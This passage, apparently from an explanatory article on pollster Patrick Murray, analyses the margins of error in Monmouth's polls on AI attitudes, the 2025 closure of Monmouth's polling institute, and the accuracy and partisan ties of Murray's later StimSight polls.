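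The issue poll was less precise than Monmouth's October 2024 election poll, even though its population was known in advance and the two polls interviewed almost the same number of people. A simple random sample of 805 people has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, but Monmouth published a margin of 5.7 for the issue poll, which allowed for the design effect. The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, (5.7 ÷ 3.45)², or about 2.7. Dividing 805 by the design effect gives an effective sample of about 295, so the poll was only as precise as a simple random sample of that size. The election poll interviewed 802 registered voters and had a design effect of 1.41, which gives an effective sample of almost 570.

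The 2015 release gave a margin of 3.1 points, which is the figure for a simple random sample, without adjusting for the design effect. If the design effect was the same as in 2023, the real margin was about 5.1 points. The margin on the change between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, √(5.7² + 5.1²), or about 7.6 points. The table shows the results of this method for several questions, using the actual percentages.

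| Answer | 2015 | 2023 | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent AI developments | 12% | 35% | +23 | 6.4 |
| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | 44% | 55% | +11 | 7.6 |
| Very worried about human existence | 16% | 25% | +9 | 6.2 |
| AI would do more good than harm | 11% | 9% | −2 | 4.6 |
| Self-driving delivery trucks are a good idea | 29% | 35% | +6 | 7.1 |
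| Armed military AI drones are a good idea | 40% | 34% | −6 | 7.4 |

The increase in worry is therefore bigger than chance would normally produce. The changes on trucks and drones, which Monmouth's release described as slight shifts in opinion, are small enough to be chance. The "majority" may also not be one, since with a margin of error of 5.7 points, the true figure could be 49 percent rather than 55.

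The question about a regulator is open to Murray's own objection. The idea may not have come from ordinary people, since the release credits it to "some political leaders." Interviewers asked people whether they favored or opposed it but not how much they cared. Nine percent of respondents had never heard of artificial intelligence before the interview, yet only 4 percent said they did not know whether the government should regulate it. At least 5 percent therefore gave an opinion on regulating something they had just learned about. When asked about AI's threat to human existence, the share with no opinion rounded to zero.

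In April 2023 the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults similar questions online. Seventy percent wanted an FDA-like regulator and 21 percent did not. The organization also came closer to measuring how much people cared. It asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72 percent answered "only a little" or "not at all." Those answers are compatible with Monmouth's results, since people can say a danger worries them when an interviewer brings it up but rarely think about it otherwise.

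The answers on good and harm are much harder to reconcile. Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent expected more good than harm, compared with Monmouth's 9 percent. Sampling error cannot explain a 39-point gap, and three months of news probably cannot either. The polls used different kinds of samples. Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers from Prolific, an online survey pool, and used a statistical model to project their answers onto the population. Rethink Priorities also found that people who used the internet less were generally more concerned about AI, so an online sample may understate concern somewhat.

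The wording is a more likely cause. Monmouth's interviewers had described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves" and then asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to" develop it. Rethink Priorities suspected that the description made people imagine hostile machines. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, had called it "relatively scary" the day after Monmouth published the poll. Murray had a reason to keep the old wording, because it let him compare the answers with those a polling firm got in 1987 to the same question about good and harm. But by 2023 many respondents already knew of a chatbot, and the question still asked them to imagine a machine that scientists might one day build.

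More recent surveys find greater worry about human survival, though their wording varies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a lower figure from another poll. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

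## The closing of the institute in 2025 and Murray's own firm

On March 7, 2025, the New Jersey Globe, a political news site, broke the news that Monmouth planned to close its polling institute. Fox and Wildstein (2025), in *Monmouth University will shutter its gold-standard polling institute*, cited unnamed sources with direct knowledge of the matter. They wrote that Murray was not leaving voluntarily and would receive a severance package, the details of which were still under discussion. Murray declined to comment.

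The university's president, Patrick Leahy, confirmed the closure in a letter to colleagues five days later. In *Important Update on the Monmouth University Polling Institute*, he set the date at July 1 and explained that he and the board of trustees had decided after a year-long review of all the university's centers and institutes. The institute had three employees at the time, according to The Outlook's *Monmouth shuts down Polling Institute* (2025).

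### The reasons for the closure

In his letter, Leahy praised Murray for building one of the country's top polls but said that public polling no longer fit the university's strategic goals. He wrote that changes in politics and the media had made polling harder and more expensive, and that attempts to connect the institute with students and the rest of Monmouth's academic work had met with "mixed results." He planned to spend the money on activities that helped students directly. Christopher Maher, who chaired the board, told The Outlook that the trustees had judged each center by its value to students, academic programs and faculty, and that the institute had fallen short.

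The Globe's sources said some university leaders thought the institute lost too much money and attracted too few students to Monmouth. These leaders also thought any inaccurate poll could damage the university's image.

Both accounts cite money and students, although involving enrolled students is different from recruiting new ones. Only the Globe's sources mentioned embarrassment over wrong polls. Leahy had little reason to raise that in a farewell letter, so its absence there doesn't disprove the claim, but the claim depends on anonymous people describing what others felt. Monmouth also kept the institute open for more than three years after its inaccurate 2021 poll, so that poll is unlikely to have been the immediate cause of the closing.

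A professor who had worked with the institute, speaking anonymously to The Outlook, wondered whether Monmouth closed it for fear that unwelcome poll results would provoke the Trump administration, which was already targeting universities. The professor had no evidence and admitted not knowing. If Leahy's review took a year, it began well before Trump won the 2024 election, though Leahy announced the decision after Trump took office.

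Neither Leahy nor Maher put a figure on what the institute cost or earned, so outsiders cannot judge how much Monmouth stood to save.

### Should a university pay for public polls?

Cliff Zukin, who had helped Monmouth start its poll, told New Jersey Monthly in 2018 that small schools use a poll as a "loss leader for visibility." A loss leader is a product that a shop sells below cost to attract customers. The university pays for good pollsters, and its name appears on television next to their numbers. Dan Cassino, who runs Fairleigh Dickinson University's poll, made a similar point in NJ Spotlight News' *NJ to lose prominent political poll* (2025). He said public pollsters give their best product away, so they need either paying clients or a university that treats the expense as advertising.

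That bargain lasts only as long as the university values the attention. Leahy wrote that the institute had raised Monmouth's profile "at its height," but told The Outlook that it no longer created much buzz. He thought Monmouth got more from its rankings, its new research designation, 70 televised games and its Bruce Springsteen archive. Jaime Myers, a health professor who had spent a year as a fellow at the institute, disagreed and called its media coverage free advertising. Neither cited data on applications or enrollment.

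Murray distrusted the head-to-head numbers that reporters wanted most, and he stopped publishing them. This may have made the polls less useful to Monmouth, which funded them for publicity, though nobody at the university gave it as a reason for the closure. Monmouth also lost its best-known source of praise that month, when ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight.

Leahy's complaint about students is easier to assess. Abel Rymar, a political science student and an intern at the institute, rejected the official explanation and told The Outlook that the poll's prestige made a Monmouth degree more valuable. He wanted the university to put academic research ahead of "another building dedicated to Bruce Springsteen." But the internship task he described was looking up the chiefs of staff and legislative directors in political offices, which gave him useful contacts but little training in survey research.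 Michael Richison, an art professor, made more than 40 animations from the institute's data in 2020. Myers said that working with Murray had revived her own research. These people benefited, but they were few, and most were faculty, so "mixed results" seems fair.

The better argument for the poll rests more on the state's interests than on Monmouth's. Ashley Koning, who directs the Rutgers polling center, told NJ Spotlight News that polls bring the public's views to policymakers and the press. Cassino called them the main way elected officials learn what people think about policy. Everyone in New Jersey could use Monmouth's findings for free, but a private university paid for much of the work, so closing the institute could make sense for Monmouth and still be bad for the state.

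Chris Russell, a Republican consultant who worked for Jack Ciattarelli in 2021, did not think the state would lose anything from the closing. "I'm a fan of no public polls," he told NJ Spotlight News, since any serious campaign does its own polling. He said that Monmouth's final poll in 2021 had deprived Ciattarelli of money, momentum and probably votes. Donors tend to avoid candidates who seem certain to lose, but Russell gave no evidence that the poll lost Ciattarelli votes. A poll showing Phil Murphy far ahead could just as easily have kept Democrats at home, and Democratic turnout was lower than expected.

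### Polling in New Jersey after Monmouth

When Cassino started polling in New Jersey almost 20 years before Monmouth's announcement, six or seven polls regularly surveyed the state. After the announcement, he counted two, his own and the Rutgers-Eagleton Poll. Those were also the only New Jersey-based pollsters to cover the state's general elections for president and Senate in 2024, according to Fox and Wildstein. Stockton University still polled on other subjects, and Quinnipiac had mostly stopped polling in the state after 2018.

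The loss was greatest in races for the U.S. House. In 2024, Monmouth conducted the only independent poll of any House race in New Jersey. *Kean, Altman neck-and-neck in Monmouth NJ-7 poll* (Fox, 2024) reported that 46 percent of registered voters in the 7th District would definitely or probably vote for the Republican, Tom Kean Jr., and 44 percent for the Democrat, Sue Altman. Kean won by five points.

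Fox and Wildstein warned that the state's competitive House races in 2026 might have no independent polls. In the 2nd District, the only published poll that fall seems to have come from a Democratic firm. It had Republican Jeff Van Drew ten points ahead in October, but he lost by three. An independent poll might have missed the upset too, but voters and reporters had nothing to compare with the partisan poll.

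Siena University in New York chose a different way to sustain its poll. In 2026 its research institute, which has polled with The New York Times since 2013, announced a "strategic integration" with ReconMR, a commercial firm that conducts large-scale surveys. Under the plan in the Siena Research Institute's *SRI's Next Chapter*, the two become one organization, with Siena supplying academic and polling expertise and ReconMR handling data collection and analytics. Monmouth had used outside partners and clients to help pay for polls, but it had no such merger. Siena's announcement included no financial terms, so it is unclear how much the university still pays or who could decide to drop a public poll that loses money.

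### StimSight Research

Murray started StimSight Research in April 2025, before the institute formally closed. The name combines "stimulus" and "insight." The firm offers research and strategic advice to businesses, non-profits and advocacy groups, according to its launch announcement in Insider NJ. Its services include studying opinion on policy, evaluating consumer services, gathering feedback from clients' staff and tracking demographic trends.

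In the announcement, Murray described his background as "rooted in social psychology" and said that communicating well requires understanding people's "gut-level motivators." He considered research into these motivators too nuanced for the polls that the media report. His interest in what motivates people fits his habit of listening to them in diners.

Murray continued to conduct media polls. From July 18 to 24, 2025, StimSight surveyed 1,108 probable voters about the race for governor. Insider NJ's *StimSight Research Poll for InsiderNJ* (2025) reported that Democrat Mikie Sherrill led Ciattarelli, who was running again, by 48 percent to 42, with 9 percent undecided. Like Murray's later Monmouth polls, the survey also measured how firm this support was; 32 percent of voters were definite about Sherrill and 31 percent about Ciattarelli. Its headline result, however, was again one candidate's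 lead among probable voters, the format Murray had abandoned at Monmouth.

Sherrill won in November by about 14 points, so the poll's lead was about eight points too small. The July poll was not a final forecast, since the race had more than three months left to change. Later polls did no better. Rutgers University's *Sherrill and Ciattarelli Are in Close Race for New Jersey Governor* put her only five points ahead a few weeks before the vote. A Rutgers-Eagleton poll from June had given her a 20-point lead, and Wildstein (2025), in *New poll shows a six-point lead for Sherrill in N.J. governor's race*, called its sampling "largely debunked." The June poll was still closer to the result than StimSight's poll or Rutgers' October poll, perhaps by luck.

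In 2026 StimSight polled the 7th District twice for Insider NJ. In May, two weeks before the Democratic primary, it found Rebecca Bennett, a former Navy helicopter pilot, well ahead of three opponents. In September, its poll of 498 likely voters had her ahead of Kean, 47 to 42 percent. She won on November 3, by 16.7 points in the final count. The table compares the candidates' shares in the three polls with their shares of the vote.

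| Race | Dates of poll | Winner: poll | Winner: vote | Main opponent: poll | Main opponent: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, 2025 | July 18–24 | Sherrill 48% | 57% | Ciattarelli 42% | 43% |
| 7th District Democratic primary, 2026 | May 17–20 | Bennett 36% | 45% | Shah 19% | 20% |
| 7th District general election, 2026 | September 8–12 | Bennett 47% | 58% | Kean 42% | 41% |

In each case the main opponent's share of the vote was almost exactly what the poll had shown, while the winner's was 9 to 11 points higher than in the poll. Undecided voters probably explain part of this, as 10 percent had not chosen a candidate in the September poll. But there is no simple rule for assigning them to candidates. In 2021 they seemed to go to Ciattarelli, who was behind.

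The September poll's margin of error was 4.7 points, so chance could have moved Bennett's five-point lead by about nine points either way. The New Jersey Globe (2026) reasonably headlined its story "Poll: NJ-7 race is too close to call." The lead was off by almost 12 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Opinion may have shifted in the seven weeks before the election. Salant (2026), in *Rebecca Bennett ousts Rep. Tom Kean Jr. in 7th District*, cited Kean's long absence from Washington, his stock trades and his loyalty to Trump as campaign issues.

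Insider NJ reported that 89 percent of Bennett's supporters in the poll were extremely motivated to vote, compared with 75 percent of Kean's. Counting only those supporters would have given Bennett about 57 percent to Kean's 43, a 14-point lead that was much closer to the result. But this calculation was made in hindsight, and the same method would have failed badly in Virginia in 2021.

### Sponsors and party clients

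Insider NJ's owner and publisher, John F.X. Graham, is a Democratic National Committeeman who raised money for Sherrill's campaign, according to Wildstein. The New Jersey Globe's *Patrick Murray poll gives Bennett clear lead in NJ-7* (2026) disclosed that John Graham and the site's chief executive, Michael Graham, also gave money to Bennett. The Globe competes with Insider NJ, but readers of the polls needed to know about these ties. The results show no sign that Murray favored his sponsor's candidates, since all three polls underestimated them.

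Murray's work for the Middlesex County Democratic Organization was a larger departure from his role at Monmouth. For the 2025 election, StimSight identified voters the party could mobilize and the messages to use with them. The American Association of Political Consultants gave this work a Pollie Award for local and regional polling in March 2026. Kevin McCabe, the county organization's chairman, said in StimSight's announcement, published by Insider NJ, that Murray's analysis had been crucial to getting those voters to the polls. McCabe was the client, however, and did not estimate how many extra votes the work produced.

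A jury of political consultants chooses the Pollie winners for creativity and effectiveness, whereas FiveThirtyEight had graded Monmouth on its accuracy and, later, on how much it disclosed. A party has good reason to keep its list of persuadable voters secret, so outsiders cannot check this kind of research as they could Monmouth's polls.

In Middlesex County, Murray was helping Democrats win, whereas at Monmouth he had described his job as making the public's voice heard when leaders made decisions. Critics of his future public polls can now point to a Democratic client. The work does not support Chris Christie's old charge that Murray was a Democratic operative, because he did it after leaving Monmouth, and in 2018 he had told New Jersey Monthly that he belonged to no party and voted "all over the place."
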